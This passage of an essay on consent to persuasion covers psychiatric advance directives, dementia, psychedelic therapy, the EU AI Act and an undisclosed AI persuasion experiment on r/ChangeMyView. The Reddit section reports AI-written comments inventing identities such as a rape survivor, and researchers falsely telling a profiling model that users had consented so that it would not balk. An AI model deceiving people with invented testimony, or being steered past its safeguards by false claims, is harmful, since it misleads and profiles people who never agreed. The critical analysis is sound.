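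A model can also satisfy the rule without disclosing anything, because it only has to be willing to disclose if asked. A chatbot that would truthfully admit its aim but is never asked might persuade people nearly as much as one that hides it. What a model is willing to disclose also depends on how its developer trained it, so one that has learned to treat flattery as kindness might describe its flattery openly.

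*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) sets a stricter standard by defining rational persuasion as a process with transparent goals. In experiments with 10,101 people, the researchers gave one version of a model a covert goal but told it not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone. Under their definition, even an entirely truthful argument from this version would not be rational persuasion, because people did not know its goal. The researchers explained the experiment afterwards with a video and a compulsory comprehension quiz. A developer could use the same kind of explanation and quiz before a conversation, then ask people whether they want to go ahead.

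## Consent given in advance to psychiatric treatment

A woman in a manic episode refuses the medicine she asked for when she was well. A month later, she may be glad that her doctors gave it to her anyway, or she may still be furious. Psychiatric researchers have collected people's views on treatment both before and after it for decades, though seldom from the same people. Researchers on AI persuasion have also rarely asked the same person about a technique both before and after exposure.

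Doctors treat mania and psychosis partly to change how a patient thinks, including what she thinks of the treatment. Her later approval may therefore be a product of the treatment, as Bob's approval was of his conversion. But the illness may equally have produced her refusal, so her answer just before treatment isn't neutral either. It is better to ask her when she is well, which is possible for many people with bipolar disorder because their episodes come and go. Most have also been through an episode before, so unlike someone deciding whether to become a vampire, they know roughly what they are deciding about.

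### Overruling a later refusal

In a self-binding directive, also commonly called a Ulysses contract, a person who is well authorises treatment for a future crisis, to be given even if she refuses it at the time. *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues, 2023) explains that the name Ulysses contract comes from the hero who had his sailors tie him to the mast because he wanted to hear the Sirens sing.

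The Netherlands has had a law on these directives since 2008. Fivoor's *Wat is een zelfbindingsverklaring?* (2020), a factsheet from a Dutch care provider, recommends them mainly for people whose illness fluctuates and who have had care before, often compulsory, so that they have preferences about it. The patient writes down, among other things:

- which kinds of compulsory care staff may use, and for how long
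- the circumstances in which staff may use them
- which people close to the patient the clinician may contact.

For example, a woman might write that if she has barely slept for four nights and has started giving away money, staff may admit her for up to three weeks and give her a particular drug, but may not put her in seclusion. This is general prior consent, since she doesn't know when the crisis will come. But it is much more definite than agreeing to "methods of persuasion that you will not notice", and she could easily name things it rules out.

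When those circumstances arise and she refuses care, her clinicians can't act on the document alone. Before authorising compulsory care, a Dutch judge checks that the patient has a mental disorder, that it creates a risk of harm, and that the care is proportionate and a last resort (*Autonomy and compulsory care in the Netherlands*, 2025). A manic patient may spend her savings while waiting for authorisation, which can take more than four weeks according to *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (Scholten, Efkemann and colleagues, 2023), a comparison of three countries.

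A woman who writes a self-binding directive can rewrite or withdraw it while she is well. But *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* (Potthoff, Finke and colleagues, 2022), a German interview study, explains that she can't revoke it in the circumstances she wrote it for, since otherwise it would be useless. Somebody therefore has to judge whether a woman who tears up her directive after two bad nights has changed her mind or is falling ill. This is hardest to judge early in an episode, which is also when treatment could prevent the most damage.

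In *Self-binding directives in psychiatric practice* (2023), Stephenson, Gieselmann and colleagues reviewed 50 articles and found that writers cite the patient's autonomy both for and against such directives. The reviewers favour "capacity-sensitive" directives, which apply only once the patient has lost the ability to make the decision. King's College London's *A systematic review of the reasons behind self binding directives* lists the safeguards they want in pilot schemes, such as help with drafting, an assessment of the patient's capacity and independent review. Waiting until capacity has gone protects patients who have really changed their minds, but it rules out some of the early treatment they may have wanted the directive to secure.

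Dutch law also gives less weight to an earlier refusal than to earlier consent. According to *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making* (2025), doctors can override a patient's advance refusal of psychiatric treatment if the patient poses a serious risk of harm and meets the other criteria for compulsory care. The prior-consent test would give the refusal at least as much weight as consent. The law differs from the test partly because it also protects other people.

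Few Dutch patients have completed a directive, and clinicians rarely use them, van Melle and colleagues report.

### Why patients want them

More people support consenting to psychiatric treatment in advance than actually do it. In 2017, a British charity sent its mailing list a survey, which 932 people with bipolar disorder answered. It asked whether it was a good idea for staff to follow a person's advance plan even if the person rejected it while ill. Of those who completed the survey, 77% said yes, 13% were undecided and 10% said no.

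*Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) analysed the explanations that 565 of these people gave. Of the 565, 82% were in favour of the directives, 7% were undecided and 12% were against. Support looks higher than in the full group largely because undecided people were less likely to give a usable explanation.

Among supporters of the directives, 89% said that illness distorts their thinking, while only 13% mentioned practical benefits such as getting treatment in time. Gergel and colleagues note that writers usually justify the directives as a way to reduce risk by getting people treated sooner. Many supporters described the ill self as a stranger. One said that they wanted to die only when depressed, and that it would be unfair for doctors to act on that wish. In Enoch's terms, these people see their refusals as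 alien to their own commitments. Others cared more about having the final say. One had given staff permission to detain them and wrote, "It gives back the power to me."

About half of the 65 opponents had practical worries, for example that they would change their minds and forget to update the plan, and 40% objected that their thinking when unwell could still be valid. One found mania happy and productive and wanted no treatment for it, but felt differently about depression. A directive could make that distinction, but this person expected a psychiatrist to push for one that covered both. Four people in the whole group feared undue influence from relatives, clinicians or others. So even a directive written before treatment can be influenced by the people who will carry it out.

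We can't estimate from the survey how many people would sign. Only 5.6% of the mailing list completed it, and most of those who explained their views were white British and well educated. The question began with the statement that some people think such a document is a good idea, which is a small nudge towards agreement. Respondents were also asked about the idea in general, and a care plan can refuse hospital as well as request it. Some opponents seem to have had refusals in mind, because they worried that a plan to stay at home would prevent doctors from treating someone in danger.

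*Why have I not been told about this?* (2019), an earlier analysis of the survey, found that respondents who had received compulsory treatment were more interested in self-binding, as were those who trusted mental health services. People whom compulsory treatment had left distrustful may have been less likely to respond.

### Treatment justified by later thanks

Most people who go into hospital against their will have not written a directive. The psychiatrist Alan Stone argued in 1975 that their expected gratitude could justify treating them. In *Mental Health and Law*, a review of Stone's book, Peele (1976) traces this argument to a problem with many American laws, which let doctors commit only people they judged dangerous. Stone doubted that psychiatrists could predict danger, and he thought a strict standard of proof would release the patients hospitals could treat and detain those they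 couldn't.

He proposed asking instead whether a patient, after recovering, would thank the doctors for treating him against his will. This "thank you theory" applied only if the illness was serious and reliably diagnosed, the patient was incompetent to refuse, and the institution was decent and likely to help.

In Stone's own formulation, which Robitscher quotes in another review, the test is whether a reasonable man with the patient's illness would give up some freedom in that particular institution in exchange for treatment with a known range of results. This is the hypothetical consent of someone other than the patient. A man who will never be grateful may still have an illness for which most reasonable people would accept treatment. The thanks test, by contrast, is a prediction about the patient himself, and researchers can check whether such predictions come true.

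In *A study of enforced treatment in relation to Stone's “thank you” theory*, Beck and Golowka (1988) interviewed 104 patients at a state hospital and saw 60 of them again at discharge. Nearly two thirds of the 60 were involuntary patients who had doubted that hospitalization would help, and 15 of these, about four in ten, now thought it had.

For *Patients’ Revisions of Their Beliefs About the Need for Hospitalization* (1999), Gardner, Lidz and colleagues interviewed 433 people within two days of admission to hospitals in Pennsylvania and Virginia. About a third were involuntary patients. They interviewed 62% of the group again some weeks after discharge. Of 64 patients who had said at admission that they did not need to be in hospital, 33 now said that they had needed it. Only 9 of the 198 who had said they needed it changed their minds. But the 64 included people who had entered voluntarily.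 Among those whom doctors had committed, 61% still believed that they had not needed it.

After treatment, patients did not remember being coerced less or treated more fairly, as they should have if a better mood had made them kinder about everything. Those who had come to think hospital was necessary were, as a group, no happier about how they had got there. Gardner and colleagues therefore considered "thank you" a misleading name for the theory.

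Later studies have mostly followed involuntary patients. In England, researchers recruited patients from 22 hospitals and asked them a year later to rate their admission from 0 (entirely wrong) to 10 (entirely right), counting only scores above 5 as approval. In *Involuntary admission from the patients' perspective*, O'Donoghue, Lyne and colleagues (2010) asked 81 patients of a Dublin hospital whether their admission had been necessary, and a follow-up included 68 of them a year after discharge. *Use of Coercive Measures during Involuntary Psychiatric Admission and Treatment Outcomes* covers 1,353 patients in ten European countries. At a London hospital, researchers later asked voluntary and involuntary patients who had lacked the capacity to decide about treatment whether doctors had made the right decisions for them.

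| Patients | When researchers asked again | Share they reached | Share who approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania and Virginia, those who had denied needing hospital (Gardner and colleagues) | 2 to 6 weeks after discharge | 62% of the full sample | 52% |
| England | 1 year after admission | 51% | 40% |
| Dublin, first interview (O’Donoghue and colleagues) | not applicable | not applicable | 72% |
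| Dublin, follow-up | 1 year after discharge | 84% | 60% |
| Ten European countries | 3 months after admission | 67% | 63% |
| London, those who had lacked capacity | about 1 month after admission | 82% | 58% of those who answered |

The questions differed, so we can't rank the hospitals by these figures. A patient may think an admission was necessary and still think staff handled it wrongly.

Patients who dropped out could also change the approval rate. In England, 778 of the 1,570 eligible patients agreed to a first interview, and researchers reached 396 of them a year later. About 158 of these, or 40%, approved. If everyone who dropped out after the first interview disapproved, the rate among the 778 would be 20%, and if they all approved it would be 69%. Neither extreme is likely, but with a range this wide, the 40% is weak evidence of how many of the 778 approved. In Dublin, where researchers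 lost few people, approval still fell over time. A third of those reached had changed their view, mostly for the worse, so early approval may not last.

### What the thanks are worth

These figures suggest that a doctor who overrides a refusal can't be confident that the patient will later be grateful. Stone could reply that his test concerns patients who have recovered, and the London study gives him some support. Of the 35 patients who had regained the capacity to decide, 29 (83%) said that doctors had made the right decisions, compared with 20 (41%) of the 49 who answered but had not regained it.

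However, the doctor has to decide before knowing who will regain capacity, and only 37% of the London patients had done so after a month. The way capacity was measured may also have inflated the approval rate. Interviewers assessed, among other things, whether patients appreciated that the information about illness and treatment applied to them. Patients who reject their diagnosis will tend to do badly on this, and they are also the least likely to approve of the treatment.

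Approval can also come from deference. The London researchers considered that patients might have said what they thought would get them home sooner, though the interviewer told them their answers would not affect their care. A patient may also sincerely adopt her doctors' view because everybody around her holds it. The Blog of the APA's *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (2026) describes someone who agrees to risky surgery after growing up in a society that values only productive lives. Her consent is sincere, but we may doubt that it fully justifies the surgeon in operating. Similarly, a patient who has heard for months that her anger was a symptom may come to see it as one. She may be right, but her gratitude alone doesn't show that she is.

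All the studies followed people who had entered hospital, so they don't show whether the patients would have been grateful for a different decision. If doctors had left some of them alone, a few might have died, and others might have recovered at home and been grateful for that. Katsakou found that patients who thought their admission was wrong often believed that something less coercive would have been enough. Both treating a person and leaving her alone could pass Stone's test if she would be grateful either way.

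The philosopher Eric Chwang defends consent given after the event against some of these doubts. He points out that people can misjudge their suffering when they anticipate it as well as when they look back on it, and he sees no reason to think that errors in hindsight are more common. At most, he argues, such errors are a reason to restrict both kinds of consent to cases where they don't occur. His point about accuracy seems fair, but a doctor who has to act now can't rely on consent that the patient might give later.

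Gardner and colleagues quote a more modest defence by the philosopher Alan Wertheimer, that if a reasonable number of patients come to approve, this may show that doctors were right not to give too much weight to their refusals. Later approval does not cancel those refusals, however. Unlike Enoch's unconscious patients, these people were awake and said no, so treatment overrode the decisions even of those it brought closer to their own commitments. The means of treatment also seem to matter separately. In the ten-country study, 58% of patients who had received forced medication approved of their admission, compared with 65% of the others, although those who received it may have been more severely ill or more opposed from the start.

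Patients' views of treatment for anorexia are similarly mixed. *Ethical issues related to restrictive practices for anorexia nervosa in young people*, a literature review, reports that many young people are later grateful for compulsory treatment, particularly when they have good relationships with their carers and clinicians. In *Severe and Enduring Eating Disorders*, many patients acknowledged that they had needed inpatient care but still disliked how it had controlled them.

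These studies begin when the patient is already in hospital. To compare an informed prior judgment with a later one, researchers would have to follow people with advance directives during and after a crisis. If those people later approved of their treatment more often than patients without directives, that would be some evidence that their earlier agreement mattered, though people who write directives may already have been more favourable to treatment.

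### How long an earlier consent lasts

A person with bipolar disorder can confirm or rewrite her directive each time she recovers, but someone with dementia may never be able to reconsider. Ronald Dworkin and the legal scholar Rebecca Dresser disagreed about whether the earlier wishes of a person with dementia should still bind her doctors.

In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Dworkin discussed Margo, a real woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student had described as remarkably happy. She enjoyed peanut butter and jelly sandwiches, painted much the same picture over and over, and read mysteries while jumping between pages. Dworkin supposed that years earlier, when fully competent, she had signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness if she developed Alzheimer's, and that she now had pneumonia and antibiotics would probably save her.

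Dworkin argued that the doctors should withhold the antibiotics. He distinguished experiential interests, such as the pleasure of a sandwich, from critical interests, which concern what makes a life good as a whole. Margo still has experiential interests, but she can no longer form a view of her life as a whole, so her earlier view is the only one she has. For Dworkin, autonomy matters because it lets people shape their lives according to their own character and values. Margo's present wishes no longer serve that purpose, so they can't cancel her earlier decision.

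Dresser replied in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995) that Margo as she is now enjoys her life and has an interest in its continuing. She argued that many people take life as it comes rather than living by an overall plan. People who sign directives often know little about dementia, and nobody makes sure that they are informed the way a surgeon informs a patient. They may imagine misery and not foresee that they could be content. Dresser also took seriously the possibility that so little of Margo's memory and character survives that the directive is effectively another person's. If so, enforcing it would be more like letting a stranger decide when Margo dies than keeping a promise to her.

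The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska later suggested a position between the two. In *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999), she argued that many people with Alzheimer's still value things well after they lose their grasp of their life story. A man who cannot remember last week may still think it important to help his family, and she would give weight to what he values now.

Dutch law partly agrees with Dworkin. Under the euthanasia act, which appears in English in the Euthanasiecommissie's *Wet toetsing levensbeeindiging op verzoek en hulp bij zelfdoding*, a physician may, but need not, follow a written request from a patient who can no longer express her will, if she was able to judge her own interests when she wrote it. In 2016 a doctor ended the life of a woman with advanced dementia after secretly putting a sedative in her coffee, and relatives held her when she moved during the procedure.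 Her directive had asked for euthanasia when she herself thought the time was right, and much depended on that phrase, which she could no longer explain. A court acquitted the doctor, and in 2020 the Dutch Supreme Court confirmed that doctors may act on such requests in advanced dementia.

Dworkin's argument doesn't apply to most cases of persuasion, because it requires that the person has lost the ability to reconsider. A woman who has been changed by a companion chatbot over a year is usually as competent as before. If she now wants to stop, her agreement from last year can't bind her to continue. But if she wants to continue after once ruling that out, her competence doesn't settle whether the influence is acceptable, since the chatbot may have produced the wish.

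### Agreeing to a change of outlook

Psychedelic therapy is closer to changing someone's beliefs, because some patients come out of it with a different view of religion, death or the nature of reality. A patient takes a drug such as psilocybin, the active compound in certain mushrooms, and spends several hours under its effects with therapists present. Researchers have tested the therapy for conditions including depression and addiction.

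Timmermann and colleagues (*Psychedelics alter metaphysical beliefs*, 2021) surveyed people before and after they used psychedelics. On average, people moved away from the view that reality is purely physical and towards the view that consciousness exists throughout nature. Most of the shifts remained six months later. The survey had no control group, but data from a separate controlled trial showed shifts in the same direction. The changes were also associated with better mental health, so a patient's later approval of treatment might reflect the new beliefs, relief from depression, or both.

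Smith and Sisti argued in *Ethics and ego dissolution* (2021) that the consent process for psilocybin should be more thorough than for other psychiatric drugs and should cover possible changes in personality and worldview. A lifelong atheist may be desperate for relief from depression but not want to start believing in a cosmic mind. Although nobody can tell her what the experience will be like, her doctors can tell her that such changes happen and roughly how often, and she can decide whether to accept the risk.

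She also needs to know what the therapists will do while the drug is working. In Timmermann and colleagues' data, more impressionable people changed their beliefs more. Her agreement to take psilocybin does not permit a therapist to promote his own spirituality while it is working. She and her therapists can settle this in the preparatory sessions, along with whether anyone may hold her hand. Once the drug has taken effect, she can still withdraw her consent to being touched, but not to the drug.

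### Consent in the European ban on manipulation

The European Union's AI Act mentions consent when it distinguishes treatment from manipulation. Article 5 bans AI systems that use "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness" or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the system substantially distorts people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and thereby causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

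Recital 29, which helps courts interpret the ban, adds that the ban should not affect lawful practices in medical treatment, such as psychological treatment of a mental disease, if they follow the applicable law and medical standards. It gives "explicit consent of the individuals or their legal representatives" as an example of a standard that treatment may have to meet. The recital does not let people opt out of the ban in general, so a man could not use it to authorise an investment company's chatbot to manipulate him. The recital also accepts a representative's consent, whereas the prior-consent test depends on the patient's own.

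The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited AI practices discuss a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to steer people towards healthier habits, such as giving up smoking. The Commission says the ban does not cover this chatbot because the stress of quitting is temporary and the health benefits outweigh it. This reasoning depends on the absence of significant harm, so it would apply equally to a smoker who had never agreed to subliminal messages, whereas the prior-consent test would require the chatbot to ask her first.

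## People who ask to be talked out of a belief

Some people ask to be talked out of their beliefs. Members of r/ChangeMyView post opinions and invite strangers to argue against them, and tens of thousands of people have visited a website where a chatbot tries to debunk their conspiracy theories. These requests are harder to understand than a smoker's request for help to stop wanting cigarettes, which she can make while she still wants them. To believe something is to think it true, so a person who wants to lose a belief seems to be asking somebody to make her wrong.

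Someone who asks to be talked out of a belief can want to hear the other side without accepting every way of presenting it. This makes the prior-consent test harder to apply than it first appears, even though the person requests the influence before it starts.

The puzzle is less severe once we allow that belief comes in degrees. Suppose a woman believes that her brother cheated her over their father's will, but thinks there is a 20% chance that she is wrong. If she holds a hundred beliefs with this much confidence and judges her own reliability well, about twenty of them are false. She doesn't know which, but she has a reason to want the false ones removed.

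### What evidence is worth

The statistician I. J. Good gave a general version of this reason in *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967). He proved that an ideal reasoner who has a decision to make never expects to do worse by first looking at free evidence. If $P$ is her confidence, $u(a,s)$ is the value of action $a$ when the world is in state $s$, and $e$ is what she might learn, then

$$\sum_e P(e)\,\max_a \sum_s P(s\mid e)\,u(a,s)\;\ge\;\max_a \sum_s P(s)\,u(a,s).$$

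The left side is what she expects if she looks first and then picks the best action given what she has learned. The right side is what she expects if she chooses now. Looking can't be worse on average, because she can still do what she would have done without looking. It is better whenever she might learn something that would improve her choice.

Suppose the man with the savings is 80% sure that his company will thrive. If he invests everything in it, he gains £10,000 if it thrives and loses £30,000 if it fails. He plans to do this because it is worth £2,000 on average, while spreading his money would earn a safe £1,000. Someone then offers him a free report that is right nine times out of ten, whether the company will thrive or fail. If he invests in the company only when the report is favourable, and otherwise spreads his money, his average gain rises to £6,860. He should therefore want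 the report even though he expects it to confirm his belief.

Good's result seems to conflict with an argument that the philosopher Saul Kripke presented in the 1970s, now known as the dogmatism paradox. Suppose the woman knows that her brother cheated her. Then any evidence that he didn't must be misleading, because it points to something false. She can work this out, and it is sensible to avoid misleading evidence, so she should refuse to look at his bank records. By this reasoning, anyone who knows anything should ignore all evidence against it.

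Gilbert Harman replied in *Thought* (1973) that new evidence can destroy knowledge. Once the woman has seen records that seem to clear her brother, she may no longer know that he cheated her, and then she can't dismiss them as misleading. This explains why she shouldn't ignore evidence she already has. It is less clear that the reply gives her a reason to open the records in the first place, since she could resolve now never to do so.

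By Good's theorem, an ideal reasoner has no reason to make that resolution. If she is less than certain, she expects looking at the evidence to leave her better off, or at least no worse off. If she is completely certain, no evidence she thinks possible will move her, so looking does no harm. People have reason to avoid the evidence only if they fear it will move them further than it should. Kripke thought such caution was sometimes reasonable, and remarked that he himself had not read much in defence of astrology.

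### Argument and pressure

Most people have some reason for this fear, so whether they should invite an attempt to change their minds depends on the method. Suppose the woman would value losing her belief about her brother at +10 if it is false and −10 if it is true. A friend offers to go through the letters and accounts with her and argue his side. This would remove her belief 60% of the time if it is false, but only 5% of the time if it is true. The offer is worth

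$$0.2 \times 0.6 \times 10 \;-\; 0.8 \times 0.05 \times 10 = 1.2 - 0.4 = +0.8.$$

Her mother offers to weep and tell her that she is tearing the family apart. This works 60% of the time whether or not he cheated her, so it is worth

$$0.2 \times 0.6 \times 10 \;-\; 0.8 \times 0.6 \times 10 = 1.2 - 4.8 = -3.6.$$

She is rational to invite her friend and refuse her mother, although both are equally good at removing a false belief. If her friend persuades her, there is a 75% chance that the belief was false. If her mother does, the chance is still only 20%, so she will have given up a belief that is 80% likely to be true. The tears are dangerous to her because they can change her mind, whereas an ideal reasoner would ignore them.

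The friend's argument removes false beliefs twelve times as often as true ones. That makes it worth hearing when the woman in the example is 80% sure, but if she were more than about 92% sure, she should decline it too. This doesn't contradict Good, because an ideal reasoner who was 95% sure would still be about 61% sure after hearing an argument of this strength and would keep the belief, while the woman would drop it.

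The invented broker is more like the mother than like the friend. Anyone can make up a story of ruin about a sound company as easily as about a failing one, so how persuasive the story is depends little on whether the man's plan is reckless.

To apply this reasoning, people need to know how often a method removes true beliefs as well as false ones, which persuaders rarely tell them. Knowing that an AI will do the arguing isn't enough. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), people named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly assigned a model to argue for or against it. The models could also talk people into such theories. The researchers followed up with a second conversation to correct the beliefs the model had promoted.

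### Other reasons for asking

The woman's answers depend on her wanting the truth. If she only wants to stop feeling betrayed, she may value losing the belief at +10 whether it is true or false. Her friend's argument is then worth 1.6 and her mother's tears are worth 6, so she should prefer the tears. She could choose them under the prior-consent test, provided she understood that she might end up trusting a brother who had robbed her.

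She might instead enjoy a good argument and hope to win it. Or she might want her cousins to see that she gave her brother a fair hearing, in which case she would be happy for the conversation to change nothing. In both cases she has agreed to listen, but she hasn't asked anyone to make sure she loses the belief. An assistant told "talk me out of this" can't tell these motives apart without asking.

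Psychologists have studied people who want to think differently than they do. *Wanting other attitudes* (2014), by DeMarree, Wheeler and colleagues, compared the attitudes people had with the attitudes they wanted to have. Suppose a woman rates her brother 2 out of 9 and wishes she could rate him 6, a gap of 4 points. The study found that people with larger gaps felt more conflicted, even after accounting for how mixed their feelings about the thing were. A 2017 follow-up, *On the pursuit of desired attitudes*, found that wanting a different attitude also affected how people processed information and behaved.

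So the wish to change one's mind is real and has effects. But an attitude is a liking or disliking, so the woman could want to feel warmer towards her brother and still be sure that he cheated her. A gap also doesn't show which methods she would accept for closing it.

Many people don't want to hear the other side. Frimer, Skitka and Motyl (2017), in *Liberals and conservatives are similarly motivated to avoid exposure to one another's opinions*, offered about 200 Americans a choice. They could read statements that agreed with their view of same-sex marriage and enter a draw for $7, or read statements from the other side and enter a draw for $10. About 63% chose their own side, and supporters and opponents behaved much alike. They gave up only a chance at three more dollars, but Good's theorem seems to imply that they should have read the opposing statements even without being paid.

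The explanation may be that hearing the evidence had drawbacks. In another of their studies, people expected that hearing from opponents would be tiring and frustrating and could damage relationships. But *Selective exposure partly relies on faulty affective forecasts* (Dorison, Minson and Rogers, 2019) reports five studies in which about 2,500 people overestimated how bad they would feel after hearing political opponents. Correcting the forecast reduced their avoidance by about a quarter. Some refusals in advance therefore rest on a wrong guess about the experience, as with people who imagined a default and expected to mind it.

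People who post on r/ChangeMyView are therefore unusual in seeking out what most of Frimer's participants paid to avoid. They are as plausible an example as any of people who have consented to persuasion.

### The experiment on r/ChangeMyView

In April 2024, a researcher at the University of Zurich asked a faculty ethics committee to review four studies, one of which would use AI chatbots in online forums. According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the committee called this study exceptionally challenging. It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The advice was not binding. According to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, the university later said that the lead researcher had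 left in September, before the experiment began, and that no Zurich staff or students took part in it.

From November 2024 to March 2025, the researchers posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, which bans undisclosed AI content. Their draft summary, *Can AI Change Your View?*, covers 1,061 posts, each randomly assigned to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the models received only the post. In the personalised condition, the researchers first used another model to guess the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their last 100 posts and comments. The third condition used a model trained on comments that had previously changed minds on the forum. For every post, the system generated 16 replies, used another model to judge them in a knockout tournament, and posted the winner after a random delay of ten minutes to three hours.

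Members of the forum award a "delta" to a comment that shifts their view, and the researchers counted these:

| Who wrote the comment | Share that earned a delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI, personalised | 18.0% | 13 to 25% |
| AI, generic | 16.8% | 12 to 23% |
| AI, trained on successful comments | 9.0% | 5 to 14% |
| People | 2.7% | 2 to 3% |

Profiling the posters seems to have helped very little. The personalised comments did about one percentage point better than the generic ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

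The comparison with people is hard to interpret, because the AI could make things up. Willison (2025), in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, observed that anyone allowed to invent a life story might be more persuasive than someone limited to their own, whether or not a machine does the writing. Few people would also write 16 drafts of a comment, as the AI did. The researchers left out posts that had since been deleted, which reduced the number from 1,061 to 478. This probably could not explain the whole effect, although Munger argues in *do not worry about ethical implications* that it could if the AI's comments had been more persuasive on the posts that survived. The AI's average rate was about 15%, assuming that the conditions were of similar size. If none of the deleted posts would have produced a delta, the rate would fall to about 6.6%, still more than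 twice the human rate.

False identities were common. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed 1,532 of the comments, which the moderators had released, and found that 43% claimed a first-person identity, such as a profession or a past experience. They also report that 46% targeted identity, but this figure is less informative. A language model did the coding, and it counted a comment about teenagers who want psychiatric diagnoses as targeting because it mentioned teenagers. The archive doesn't include which condition each comment came from, so we can't tell from it whether the models invented more when they had a profile.

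In their instructions to the profiling model, the researchers wrote that users "have provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data", and told the model not to worry about ethics or privacy. The researchers had never asked the users for consent, and none had given it. Munger thinks the researchers wrote the instructions this way to get around the model's safeguards, which is plausible, since a model might otherwise refuse to profile strangers.

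After the experiment ended, the researchers told the moderators, who informed the forum on 26 April 2025. AI Incident Database's *META* (2025) reproduces the moderators' post, in which they say they would have refused permission if asked. They objected that the researchers had profiled members and switched from the values-based arguments the committee had reviewed to personalised ones without going back to it. They also pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion using a downloaded copy of the forum, without experimenting on anyone there. They wrote that people came to the forum to talk to other people, not "to be experimented upon".

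The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action. The researchers at first defended the study. According to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, they later apologised, decided not to publish and permanently stopped using the data.

### What the posters had agreed to

The researchers had a point when they said that people on the forum "ask for arguments against views they hold". A person who posts there names a topic and accepts that strangers will try to change their mind about it. It would have been much harder to justify an AI sending the same people unrequested political messages.

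But the request doesn't cover everything the researchers needed it to. A poster expects to be persuaded by evidence, reasoning and personal stories, which are all normal on the forum. A true story is evidence, if only of what happened to one person. When an AI claims to be a survivor of statutory rape who is not especially traumatised, the poster receives what looks like evidence about how victims feel but is actually a sentence a model generated to persuade. It is as if the poster had invited the friend with the accounts from the earlier example, and somebody had forged some of those accounts.

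The speaker's identity matters more for testimony than for argument. *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study in which an AI changed people's beliefs whether they thought it was a machine or a person. A sound argument about teachers' pay is just as sound if a machine wrote it. But the speaker's identity is most of the evidence in testimony, so a claim that begins "as a Black man" loses that evidence if a machine wrote it. Posters could also reasonably care who they were talking to for its own sake. A member who enjoys arguing with people has wasted an evening if a machine wrote the replies, even if every fact in them was right.

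The profiling model used what people had already posted publicly under their usernames. But someone who mentions a divorce on one forum and asks about immigration on another hasn't agreed to let a stranger combine the two to persuade them. The personal data were also the easiest thing to leave out, because the profiles added little.

Agreeing to be studied is also separate from agreeing to argue with an AI, and a poster might be happy to do only one of them. A moderator told Retraction Watch that the forum gladly gives researchers data, especially when they ask first, but objected to them manipulating its members.

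People other than the poster also read the comments. Someone who came to a thread about sexual violence to support a friend had not asked for arguments against their beliefs, so the poster's request can't justify telling that reader a false story about abuse.

The moderators' answer is the closest we have to a reply from the people affected, but it isn't the same as asking them. Some posters might have accepted an AI opponent, and a few might not have minded an invented opponent, but the researchers couldn't know which posters would.

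### The researchers' case

The researchers' strongest argument was that experiments with consent can't show how people behave when they don't know that anyone is trying to persuade them, which is how they would meet a malicious bot (Ho, 2025, *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*). This argument has some support, since Rauchfleisch and Jungherr later found that reading a chatbot's instructions halved its influence. If hostile governments or companies are already running covert bots, knowing how well such bots work is useful, and a downloaded copy of the forum can't show whether a real poster would have changed their mind.

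The researchers also took some precautions. They say they reviewed every comment for harm, though their plan, which Munger quotes, allowed them to do so shortly after posting, when people could already have read the comment. They also say their accounts wrote 10 to 15 posts a day on a forum that averages 7,000. They told the moderators about the experiment although nobody had caught them. Logan MacGregor, a moderator who said the experiment left him feeling violated, still thought they were well-meaning and right about the dangers of AI.

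The argument about unaware users also fits this forum badly. People on r/ChangeMyView know that others are trying to persuade them, because the rules require every direct reply to a post to challenge it. They didn't know that a machine was writing some of the comments or that the life stories in those comments were false. If the moderators had agreed, the researchers could have sought general prior consent by announcing that an AI would write some comments over the coming months, without saying which ones. That might have made members more suspicious of everybody, but it would have allowed a fair test of whether an AI using true claims can argue better than people.

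The researchers' strongest argument is that an open study couldn't have measured how persuasive an undetected liar is. Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, explained in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* that an ethics committee may waive consent only if the risk is low, no other method is available, and the knowledge is worth it. Researchers must then tell participants as soon as possible and let them withdraw their data. Hurst would also have required the moderators' permission, much as a researcher needs a school's permission to work with its pupils. She thought that posing as a trauma therapist probably meant the study was no longer low-risk, though she admitted that she might not have foreseen it.

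Under Hurst's conditions, the study would not have gone ahead on this forum, because the moderators would have said no. If every forum refused, we would know less about covert persuasion by AI, and people who value that knowledge highly may think the loss outweighs the posters' objections. But they would then be defending the experiment by its benefits, and could no longer say that the posters had asked for it.

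### DebunkBot's recruits and its visitors

DebunkBot is an AI that argues against conspiracy theories. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand built it on GPT-4 Turbo for their 2024 study. More than 2,000 people described a conspiracy theory they believed and talked to the model for about eight minutes. In American University's *AI DebunkBot Effectively Persuades People from Believing Conspiracy Theories*, Costello says belief fell by about 20% on average and the effect was still there two months later. A fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading.

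These people had only signed up for an online study and had not asked to lose a belief. They answered a question about conspiracy theories they found convincing. The researchers told them they would be talking to a neutral AI, but its instructions were to persuade them "very effectively" to stop believing.

Later experiments show how much depended on that concealment. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, changed one feature of the conversation at a time and measured belief on a scale from 0 to 100:

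| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|
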